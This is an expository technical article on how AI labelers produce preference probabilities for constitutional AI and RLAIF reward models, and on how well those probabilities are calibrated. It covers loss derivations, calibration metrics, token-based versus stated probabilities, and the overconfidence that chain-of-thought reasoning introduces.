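# Calibration of AI-generated preference labels in constitutional AI and RLAIF

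## How AI preference labels are made and what it means for them to be calibrated

Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) train a language model using judgments of responses made by a language model rather than a person. Both descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the separate model scores highly. Human comparisons are expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at a dollar or more, and the price of one from a capable language model at less than a cent.

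The labeler, the model that compares the responses, can output the probability that response A is better, and developers can train on that probability directly. This is called a soft label, while a hard label records only the winner, as 1 or 0. A labeler is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that A is the preferred response in 70% of all the pairs where it gives A a probability of 0.7. If a labeler gives 0.95 where the evidence justifies 0.7, it still picks the right winner, but the error in the probability affects training.

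### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, uses this request as an example of a harmful prompt. Response A declines, explains that breaking into a network invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and suggests asking for the password. Response B only refuses.

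The labeler receives the conversation, a principle (a written instruction about what to prefer), and the two responses as options (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". A set of principles is called a constitution. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles. Under one of them, the labeler must judge which response is less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a text, so the developer can look up the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to sum to one. In a hypothetical case where the labeler gives 0.42 to "(A)", 0.18 to "(B)", and the remaining 0.40 to other continuations, the label for A is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7.

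That 0.7 becomes a training example for the reward model, which takes a prompt with a single response and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the difference between the two responses' scores, called the margin, fits the label as closely as the other pairs in the dataset allow. In the last stage, the language model the developer wants to train, called the policy, writes responses to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score if the policy drifts too far from its starting point. The labeler takes no part in this stage, so any error in the strength of its preference for A reaches the policy through the reward model's scores.

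In Bai and colleagues' version of constitutional AI, crowdworkers supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and an AI labeler supplied 182,831 for harmlessness, judging each by a principle drawn at random. (An earlier stage, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers, produces no preference labels.) Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both sets. A crowdworker's label records only which response was preferred, while the AI labeler's is a probability, but both kinds influence how far apart the reward model places two responses on the same scale of scores. If the AI labels are too extreme, the reward model will probably overstate differences in harmlessness relative to differences in helpfulness.

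In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google used PaLM 2 models to label pairs of responses for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, then trained each task's reward model on those labels alone. They prompted the models to choose the better response, sometimes with detailed rating instructions like those given to human annotators, but did not use a constitution. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summarization policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. So AI labels can replace human ones, at least on these tasks. The result is much weaker evidence about calibration, since a policy can improve when trained on labels that usually pick the better response but misstate how much better it is.

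The terms "constitutional AI" and "RLAIF" overlap. Bai and colleagues coined "RLAIF" for the reinforcement learning stage of constitutional AI, and Lambert treats constitutional AI as the example that started the broader field of RLAIF.

### From a probability to a margin

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a single score $r$ and turns the margin between two scores into a probability:

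$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r_A - r_B.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. For a hard label the training loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, with the margin taken as winner minus loser. For a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4], Lee and colleagues apply a softmax to the two scores, which for two responses is the same thing as $\sigma(m)$, and take the cross-entropy with the label. Writing $p$ for the label's probability that A is better, the loss on one pair is

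$$L(m; p) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr).$$

Some elementary calculus, which comes from neither paper, shows what this loss does with the size of a label. Since $\log\sigma(m) = m - \log(1+e^m)$ and $\log(1-\sigma(m)) = -\log(1+e^m)$, the expression simplifies to

$$L(m; p) = \log(1+e^m) - p\,m.$$

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - p.$$

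The gradient is the reward model's probability minus the label. At the start of training, when the reward model gives a pair a probability of 0.5, a label of 0.7 produces a gradient of −0.2 and a label of 0.99 produces one of −0.49. Gradient descent raises the margin in both cases, but the gradient from the more extreme label is almost two and a half times as large.

The push stops when $\sigma(m) = p$. The second derivative, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, is always positive, so this point is the only minimum, and solving for the margin gives

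$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the log-odds of the label. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of 0.41, a label of 0.7 to 0.85, 0.9 to 2.20 and 0.99 to 4.60. Between 0.7 and 0.99 the winner stays the same and the best-fitting margin grows more than fivefold. A hard label has no finite minimum at all: the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows.

These statements apply to a single pair whose margin can move freely. A real reward model has to fit all its pairs with one set of weights. The Bradley-Terry model adds another constraint, since the margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.84. If the labeler also gives 0.7 for A over C, no set of scores can fit all three labels exactly. How closely trained reward models match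 their labels therefore has to be measured.

The simplified loss is also linear in $p$. If a pair is labeled 0.9 under one principle and 0.5 under another, the average of the two losses equals the loss for the average label, 0.7, at every value of the margin, so the average gradient is the same too. A developer can label each pair once under a random principle, or label it under every principle and average the labels, and only the noise in the gradient changes, not its expected value. The averaging has to be done on the probabilities, because averaging the log-odds of 0.9 and 0.5 and converting back gives 0.75 instead of 0.7.

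Linearity also explains why human hard labels do not drive every margin to infinity. If seven of ten annotators choose A and three choose B, the average loss over their ten hard labels equals the loss on one soft label of 0.7, so the best margin is again 0.85.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration one needs outcomes as well as probabilities. Let $y = 1$ if A turns out to be the preferred response and $y = 0$ if B does. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, use the standard condition: $E[y \mid p = c] = c$ for every probability $c$ that the labeler states. No finite dataset can verify this for every $c$, so researchers sort the pairs into bins by stated probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE),

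$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ pairs, $\bar p_b$ is the average stated probability in the bin and $\bar y_b$ is the fraction of its pairs that A won. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of $(p-y)^2$ over all pairs, and for both measures lower is better.

Take ten invented pairs, of which A wins five, and four invented labelers.

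| Labeler | Probabilities given to A | Correct winners | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.95 on five pairs (A wins four), 0.05 on the other five (A wins one) | 8 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.1825 |
| Moderate | 0.8 and 0.2 on those same groups of pairs | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Timid | 0.6 on the five pairs that A wins, 0.4 on the five that B wins | 10 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 0.5 on every pair | none named | 0 | 0.25 |

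For the Extreme labeler, A wins 80% of the pairs in the 0.95 bin and 20% of those in the 0.05 bin, so both gaps and their average are 0.15. Eight pairs each contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier score's sum, and two each contribute 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum is 1.825, which divided by ten pairs gives a Brier score of 0.1825.

The Timid labeler always picks the right winner but is the worst calibrated of the four. The Constant labeler has a perfect ECE and is useless. The Brier score penalizes both kinds of failure but does not distinguish them. Moderate and Timid both score 0.16, although Moderate picks two wrong winners and Timid picks all ten correctly but understates its confidence. For training, the comparison between Extreme and Moderate matters most. They pick the same winners, so any measure based only on winners rates them equally. But the training loss for a label of 0.95 is lowest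 at a margin of 2.94, while the observed 80% justifies a margin of only 1.39.

Ten pairs are far too few to estimate calibration reliably. If a perfectly calibrated labeler gives A a 0.8 probability of being preferred in each of five pairs, A wins exactly four of them only 41% of the time, so small samples tend to show some calibration error even when the labeler has none.

Real labelers can also become better calibrated without getting better at picking winners. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, assigned to "A" and "B" with a reference set of votes. The model's verdict matched the majority vote on 80.74% of pairs, with an ECE of 0.1285. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by one positive constant fitted on separate data. This cannot move a probability across 0.5, so agreement stayed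 at 80.74%, while the ECE fell to 0.0827. When Gemma-2-9B instead reasoned in writing and then stated its confidence in words, its ECE was 0.0869, also lower than that of the raw token probabilities, but its agreement with the majority was lower too, at 78.93%.

The votes in this experiment came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which judged each pair ten times, each time under a randomly chosen persona, to stand in for ten annotators. The figures are clear evidence that good ranking and good calibration do not always occur together, but weaker evidence of how far Gemma's probabilities are from those of actual people.

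### Two targets for the same number

So far we have taken the outcome $y$ as given. In the literature it stands for two different things, and a labeler can be well calibrated to one and badly calibrated to the other.

In one reading, which we can call the answer-key target, every pair has a correct answer and the label is the probability that A is that answer. Bai and colleagues tested calibration this way. They wrote conversations with two candidate responses each and ranked the responses themselves for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The full set has 438 comparisons, 217 of them new and deliberately harder. They plotted the labeler's probabilities against these rankings and judged them "reasonably well-calibrated". That is a fair description of the plot, but the test is coarse. If the 438 comparisons were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 44, and an observed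 frequency near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

In the other reading, the population target, the label is the share of people in some population who would prefer A. Li and colleagues define their target this way, as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator from the population prefers a given response. Unlike the answer-key target, this target requires choosing a population.

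The two targets coincide when everyone would agree. If one of two proofs contains a subtle error that every competent reader would recognize once it was pointed out, a labeler that is 60% sure which proof is sound can reasonably give 0.6 under either target. The targets differ on contested pairs. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A, the answer key follows the majority, and the labeler can predict all of this with certainty. The right label is then 1 for the answer-key target and 0.7 for the population target. In the loss above, a label of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of 0.85, while a label of 1 puts no upper limit on the margin.

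People disagree often enough to affect what counts as a calibrated label. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that two annotators agree on 73% to 77% of pairs in the summarization data they used. If every pair had the same split of opinion, 75% agreement would correspond to a split of about 85 to 15, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. The splits surely vary, but under this simplification the population label for the majority's choice would be 0.85 on every pair. A labeler that always gave that choice 0.99 would then be overconfident, even though it always picked the same response as the majority.

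Lee and colleagues compare their best labeler's 78% agreement with human choices to the annotators' agreement rate and conclude that the labeler does well in absolute terms. But they measured the labeler only on summarization pairs where the human annotator had expressed high confidence, which presumably makes agreement easier. They also rounded each soft label to a winner before scoring, so 0.6 and 0.99 count the same, and the resulting agreement rate cannot be used to detect overconfidence under either target.

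The right target depends on what the labels replace. When a reward model is trained on votes from randomly chosen people, its best margin is the log-odds of the population share, as the ten-annotator example showed. An AI label that replaces those votes enters the same formula, so it functions as a population share regardless of what its developer intended. For helpfulness or summary quality, the population target therefore seems the natural standard, and good calibration against an answer key is not enough. A constitution is a harder case. A developer who writes a principle against helping with break-ins may want it applied correctly, regardless of how many people would agree with the result. The answer-key target fits that purpose better, but confident labels then require very large margins, even on pairs where the stakes are small.

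Even under the population target, calibration is weaker than accuracy on each pair. If a labeler gives 0.7 to a group of pairs, and the true share is 0.5 for half of them and 0.9 for the other half, it is calibrated on that group because the true shares average 0.7, but it is wrong about every pair. Li and colleagues therefore report the squared distance between the label and the estimated share on each pair alongside the ECE.

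### What recent developers disclose

In 2025 and 2026, several developers described turning AI judgments into a training signal through scores and hard verdicts rather than a probability read from two tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had the earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, averaged the judgments, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. The reward model received the 66,000 remaining pairs as chosen and rejected responses, so the score appears to have served as a filter and not as a soft label. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a judge at the online retailer Shopee that gives a reward of 1 if an output is at least as good as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reasons first, then rates each response from 1 to 5 and the pair from 1 to 6, and *Nemotron-Cascade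 2* (2026) describes combining such scores over all pairs of responses to a prompt. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss project, is the closest to constitutional AI. It has a language model score responses for adherence to a written charter and uses the scores to train the policy. Lambert describes industry's best practices as more opaque than the research literature, and reports that judges that write out their reasoning and then pick a winner have largely replaced the comparison of token probabilities.

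## Reading a probability from the labeler

The label of 0.7 in the wifi example came from the probabilities of two tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts one at a time. A developer can also ask the labeler to state a probability in words, run it repeatedly and count its votes, or have it score each response and compare the scores. The same model can give quite different labels for the same pair depending on the method, and the best method depends partly on the model's training.

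### Probabilities of the answer tokens

Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the log-probabilities that the labeler assigns to the two possible answers. Normalizing them gives the label

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_A-\ell_B).$$

Bai and colleagues use "(A)" and "(B)" as the answers. Lee and colleagues end their prompt with words such as "Preferred Response=" and apply a softmax to the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", which is the same calculation. They chose this method because it is simple to implement and conveys more information than a hard label. The log-odds of the label are $\ell_A-\ell_B$, so a reward model that fitted the label exactly would have a margin equal to the labeler's log-probability gap.

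The normalized label depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18 give a label of 0.7, and so do 0.0042 and 0.0018. In the second case, the labeler puts more than 99% of its probability on other continuations, such as an opening remark or the word "Both", and the label describes a choice between two answers it would almost never give. Developers can't detect this from the normalized label alone, so it makes sense for them to record the total probability of the two answers as well.

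In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for the verdict where the requested format places it. If the format was missing, they used the latest position where verdict tokens held more than half of the probability, and if there was no such position, they recorded a tie. When they ran small models on their own machines without asking for reasoning, they wrote the start of the answer themselves (for example "Rating A:") and read the verdict from the next token. Bai and colleagues put worked examples of the labeling task before each comparison, which presumably also moved probability onto the two expected answers.

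### Probabilities stated in words

The developer can instead ask "What is the probability that A is better than B?" and use the number in the reply. If the labeler gives separate numbers $s_A$ and $s_B$ that do not sum to one, the label is

$$p = \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}.$$

Asking the labeler to state its confidence requires no access to token probabilities, but the stated number is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for their confidence on a range of question sets. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their favored answers and were right 79% of the time.

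The direction of the error varied with difficulty. In one task, the models guessed how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and then stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. For one year either way, they stated 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For twenty years either way, they stated 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%. If the same pattern holds for preferences, stated labels will be too extreme on close pairs and not extreme enough on clear ones. These questions had factual answers, though, so the evidence for preference labels is indirect.

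Models also round the probabilities they state. In the lifespan task, 91.4% of the probabilities from chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for models trained to reason at length. Rounding has little effect on the best-fitting margin near 0.5 but a large effect near 0 and 1. Moving a label from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the margin by 0.20, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 0.75, and rounding it up to 1 turns it into a hard label.

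### Votes over repeated samples

If the developer runs the same comparison $n$ times and the labeler picks A in $k$ of them, the vote share is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

For a labeler that answers immediately, the vote share from repeated sampling is a noisy estimate of the token probability and takes more compute than reading that probability directly. Its expected value equals the normalized token probability if the developer samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and discards replies that name neither response. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution. At 0.5, an underlying probability of 0.7 yields an expected vote share of 0.84, and at zero every vote is the same. Voting is more useful when the interface doesn't provide token probabilities, or when the labeler reasons before answering and different runs reach different verdicts.

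Labels based on only a few votes can be too extreme. If the underlying probability is 0.7 and the developer takes four votes, all four agree about 25% of the time, which produces a label of exactly 0 or 1. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary vote for each side, so a result of four out of four becomes 5/6, or about 0.83.

### Scores and their averages

A labeler can also score each response separately, say from 1 to 10. The usual practice is to take whichever score the model writes, which is normally its most likely one. Lee and colleagues instead average over the whole distribution of score tokens,

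$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. (They used this average directly as a reward, without training a reward model.)

Two scores still have to become one label. Wang and colleagues test several conversions. One takes the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds a score drawn for B, and counts ties as half. With $X_A$ and $X_B$ for the two scores, and their result rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

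$$p = P(X_A > X_B) + \tfrac12 P(X_A = X_B).$$

Another compares the means and shrinks the result when the scores are uncertain. With $D = X_A - X_B$ and $\sigma_D$ for the standard deviation of $D$, the rescaled version is

$$p = \frac12\left(1+\frac{E[D]}{E|D|+\sigma_D}\right).$$

In an invented example, the labeler gives A a score of 7 with probability 0.55 and 8 with probability 0.45, and gives B a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so comparing those scores gives a label of 0.5. The formula based on means gives 0.77, and the one based on draws gives 0.84. Depending on the method, the same two distributions therefore give a best-fitting margin of 0, 1.23 or 1.62.

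Wang and colleagues found that choosing the preferred response by the mean score was more accurate than choosing by the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and datasets. Ties explain much of the gap. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 response pairs with a verified better answer, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. On those tied pairs, the mean identified the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B.

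The mean also estimated the size of the preference better than the most likely score did. On MT-Bench, where several people judged many of the pairs, Wang and colleagues measured the squared distance between each method's output and the average human judgment. Using the mean instead of the most likely score reduced this distance from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o. Because the average human judgment is a share of votes, this is evidence about the population target, although squared distance reflects both calibration and the ability to tell pairs apart.

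Whether to score responses separately or compare them directly seems to depend on the labeler. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy on RewardBench from the probabilities of a direct comparison and 88.0% from mean scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.6% from direct comparison and 79.3% from mean scores. A developer with a small labeler may therefore do better with separate scores, even with the extra step of converting them.

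### Why Bai and colleagues trusted the token probabilities

Bai and colleagues expected their labels to be fairly well calibrated because the labeler was answering a multiple-choice question. They cite a July 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, an overlapping group at Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that large pretrained models give well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt lists the options with letters and asks for a letter. A preference comparison between "(A)" and "(B)" has the same format. But the questions in that paper had correct answers, so the result supports calibration to an answer key and is little evidence that the labeler's probabilities match the share of people who prefer A.

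Bai and colleagues' calibration plot for a 52-billion-parameter labeler is a more direct check because it uses comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They don't report ECE or any other summary statistic for it.

They also report that without chain-of-thought reasoning, soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones, and they suspect that good calibration is the reason. They give no numbers for this comparison. It appears in a list of strategies that improved the diversity and quality of responses "qualitatively", so readers cannot tell how large or consistent the improvement was.

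Even if the improvement was large, calibration is only one possible explanation. Replacing every hard label with 0.8 for the winner would also have kept the best margins finite, without indicating which pairs were close. Comparing that constant label with the labeler's own probabilities would show how much of the benefit came from calibration and how much from using soft labels alone.

### What preference training does to the labeler

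The labeler behind these results was a pretrained model, trained only to predict text. Developers usually turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further on example answers and on preferences. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated on the same kind of questions, although rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature corrected much of the miscalibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions but became less so after post-training.

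There is a plausible mechanism. Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, which, as in the example of the ten annotators, rewards a model for matching the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Reinforcement learning has no such property. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for the right letter and 0 for the wrong one, A is right with probability $q$, and the model picks A with probability $p$. The expected reward is

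$$qp + (1-q)(1-p),$$

which is linear in $p$. Whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5, the model earns the most by always picking A.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this result without removing it. If $p_0$ is the starting probability and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty (a KL divergence, the standard choice), the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}.$$

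With $p_0 = q = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability rises from a calibrated 0.7 to 0.99. This calculation is an illustration, not a result from the papers above. Real preference training covers many kinds of responses and may rarely reward a model for choosing a letter, so the formula suggests the direction of the error but not its size.

A newer comparison, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), holds most other factors fixed by testing three related versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the pretrained version, one trained further on example answers, and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO version was "significantly miscalibrated", and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the proper-loss explanation, since only the DPO step departs from a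 proper loss. The test measured calibration on answers to questions, grouped by meaning, rather than on preference pairs or answer letters. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because even pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated in this sense.

The damage varies by model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when the model gave them a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. A developer who reads token probabilities from a chat model therefore needs to check that model's calibration.

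Differences in training also complicate comparisons within RLAIF. Bai and colleagues used a pretrained labeler for direct answers but an RLHF model for written reasoning, because it reasoned better. They attribute the overconfidence of the RLHF model's labels to the reasoning, but the RLHF training may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 models that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. If the explanation above is right, these labelers should have kept more of the pretrained calibration than a typical chat assistant, although agreement rates cannot confirm this.

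### Token and stated probabilities on the same pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested the two most common ways of reading a label on a stratified sample of 490 response pairs. One was the normalized probability of "A" and "B" at temperature 1. The other was the probability the labeler gave when asked directly how likely A was to be better. Landesberg sorted the results into five bins and compared each bin's mean probability with the share of its pairs that A won.

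| Range of the label | Stated: mean label | Stated: A's win rate | Token: mean label | Token: A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Most token probabilities fell below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the top bin they averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the pairs. Training on these labels pushes the margin, measured in log-odds, toward about 3.9, while the win rate justifies only 0.45. The stated probabilities in the top bin were also overconfident, but much less so. They averaged 0.88, a margin of 2.0, while A won 76% of the pairs, which justifies 1.15. The stated probabilities did worst between 0.6 and 0.8, where A won fewer than half the pairs, so a stated 0.7 was not evidence for A.

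The average gap between label and win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. This average counts every bin equally, whereas the ECE weights each bin by the number of pairs it holds. The unweighted average probably understates the error for token probabilities. If 90% of them lay in the two outer bins, split evenly, and the rest were spread evenly over the middle three, the weighted error would be about 0.32. For stated probabilities, the weighted error could be between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on the bin sizes. Weighting therefore seems unlikely to reverse the ranking, but the unweighted averages don't establish that stated probabilities are 2.3 times better calibrated.

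The study is also limited because Landesberg's appendix on the comparison does not name the model that produced the probabilities. Any noise in the reference labels would pull the win rates toward 0.5 and make both methods look more overconfident than they are. Such noise cannot easily explain the difference between the methods, though, because both cover the same pairs.

Landesberg suggests that token probabilities fail because they reflect the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format, while a direct question makes it deliberate about uncertainty. The first half of this explanation seems incomplete, because the pretrained labeler in the constitutional AI paper also had to answer with a letter, and its probabilities were reasonably calibrated. Preference training could explain the difference, but the two tests also used different models, pairs and reference labels.

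Two other results also favor stated probabilities, though less strongly. Michael and colleagues compared stated and token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on factual questions, and found that the stated ones were often slightly better calibrated. But the models reasoned before answering, which pushes token probabilities toward the extremes. Li and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B's stated confidence had lower ECE than its raw token probabilities, but not lower than its token probabilities after temperature scaling. So a stated probability looks like the better starting point for a chat-tuned labeler if the developer has no data for correcting the token probabilities.

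### Choosing the best of several responses

Most of Landesberg's study concerns a different use of a judge, picking the best of several responses to one prompt. Here GPT-5 was the judge and scored responses from 0 to 100. Across 5,000 prompts, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Yet choosing the highest-scoring of four responses achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts had better responses than others. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

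The same weakness would affect preference labels, because a label always compares two responses to one prompt. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of pairs. A tie produces a label of 0.5 both when the responses are equally good and when the scale is too coarse to separate them. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%.

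That gain did not carry over to a stricter test with four responses per prompt. Landesberg tested whether having the judge compare all six possible pairs worked better than having it score each response separately. For both judges, comparisons captured less of the improvement than separate scores did, 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 and 40 prompts, but they suggest that direct comparison does not always extract more from a labeler.

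Averaging five scores per response recovered some of the lost detail. In a test on 500 prompts, it reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg also asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. These intervals were too narrow, containing the reference value only 74% of the time. Their width still helped identify the prompts on which a better judge would improve the choice most, but the gap between the top two scores did not.

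### When the interface hides the probabilities

Developers often cannot choose which method to use. Michael and colleagues could not obtain log-probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and got no usable ones from DeepSeek's models. For GPT-4o, the interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so the researchers assigned a probability of zero to any answer option not among those five.

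That was a reasonable shortcut for their questions, where the missing options were the least likely of several. In a preference comparison, the missing option is the other response, and assigning it zero turns the soft label into a hard one. The returned list still gives a bound. If "A" has a probability of 0.90 and the fifth token on the list has 0.002, then "B" has at most 0.002, and the label is at least 0.90 / 0.902, or about 0.998. A developer could use that lower bound as the label, which keeps the best-fitting margin finite at about 6.1.

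Models with open weights avoid the problem, since anyone who runs them can read the whole distribution. With a closed model that reveals no probabilities, the developer must rely on stated numbers or votes. If the model answers immediately, votes will share the overconfidence in Landesberg's token probabilities, because each vote is drawn from the same distribution.

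## Why chain-of-thought reasoning makes labels overconfident

Most labels in the previous section came from labelers that answered immediately. Developers can instead ask the labeler to write out its reasons (the rationale) first, then read the probabilities of the two answers as before. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning. It often helps the labeler pick the better response, but it also pushes the label toward 0 or 1, even on pairs where the labeler could easily have argued for the other response.

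### The rationale names the winner

Bai and colleagues asked their labeler to "think step-by-step" about each comparison and showed it several handwritten examples of this. Its reasoning typically stated which option was better, and the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated.

Suppose the rationale in the wifi example ends with "so response (A) is less harmful". The answer that follows will almost always be "(A)", and the labeler might assign it a probability of 0.98. That probability is reasonable for the next token but a poor estimate of how likely people are to prefer A, because the labeler resolved any uncertainty while writing the rationale.

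Lee and colleagues first asked PaLM 2 to explain, in up to 512 tokens, which of two summaries was better. They then put this rationale back into the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as usual. One sample rationale, for a post about a long-distance relationship, opens with "Summary 2 is better", so the labeler named a winner before giving any reasons. One of its reasons was that Summary 1 describes the girlfriend as a college graduate, but that summary refers to her "lack of college graduation". The final step does not correct such mistakes, because "2" is the natural answer after "Summary 2 is better" whether the reasons are good or bad.

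When a rationale opens this way, a developer could instead read the probabilities of "1" and "2" in its first sentence. That would recover some of the labeler's uncertainty but lose any benefit from the reasoning that follows.

### One rationale out of many

A language model can write many different rationales for the same pair. Let $x$ be the prompt with both responses, $z$ a rationale, and $p_z$ the probability of A that the developer reads after it. The labeler's overall probability of ending at A is

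$$\bar p = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,p_z.$$

This is an average over all the rationales the labeler could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. A developer who generates one rationale sees only one value of $p_z$.

In a hypothetical example, 65% of the rationales favor A and lead to a probability of 0.98, while the other 35% favor B and lead to 0.02. The average is 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.02, or about 0.64, but no single rationale gives a label near that average. The best-fitting margin is 0.59 for the average, 3.89 for a label of 0.98 and −3.89 for a label of 0.02.

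A standard identity from probability theory shows where the doubt has gone. If the final verdict counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = E\bigl[p_z(1-p_z)\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}(p_z).$$

The first part is the uncertainty left at the answer token once the labeler has written its rationale, and the second is the variation between rationales. In the example, the answer token accounts for 0.0196 of the total of 0.2293, and variation between rationales accounts for the other 0.2097. A developer who reads one answer token therefore misses more than 90% of the labeler's uncertainty.

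The average label probability across rationales can still be miscalibrated. If 95% of the rationales favor A but only 70% of people do, the average might be 0.93, and generating more rationales will not bring it down to 0.7.

### Sampled and greedy rationales

The damage to training depends on how the developer generates the rationale. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it produces the same rationale on every run. Rationales differ between runs with sampling, which draws each token at random from the model's distribution.

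If the developer samples at temperature 1, each label is a random draw with an expected value of $\bar p$. Because the training loss is linear in the label, the expected gradient is the same as for a label of 0.64. Of a thousand pairs exactly like the one in the example, about 650 would receive a label of 0.98 and 350 a label of 0.02, and a reward model that assigned them all the same margin would still settle near 0.59. The noise in the labels averages out over the dataset unless the reward model memorizes the label of each pair.

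Calibration measures can therefore make sampled labels look worse for training than they are. Suppose people prefer A in 64.4% of these thousand pairs, regardless of which label a pair received. The sampled labels then have an ECE of 0.44 and a Brier score of 0.44. A constant label of 0.644 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.23, but it would produce the same expected gradient.

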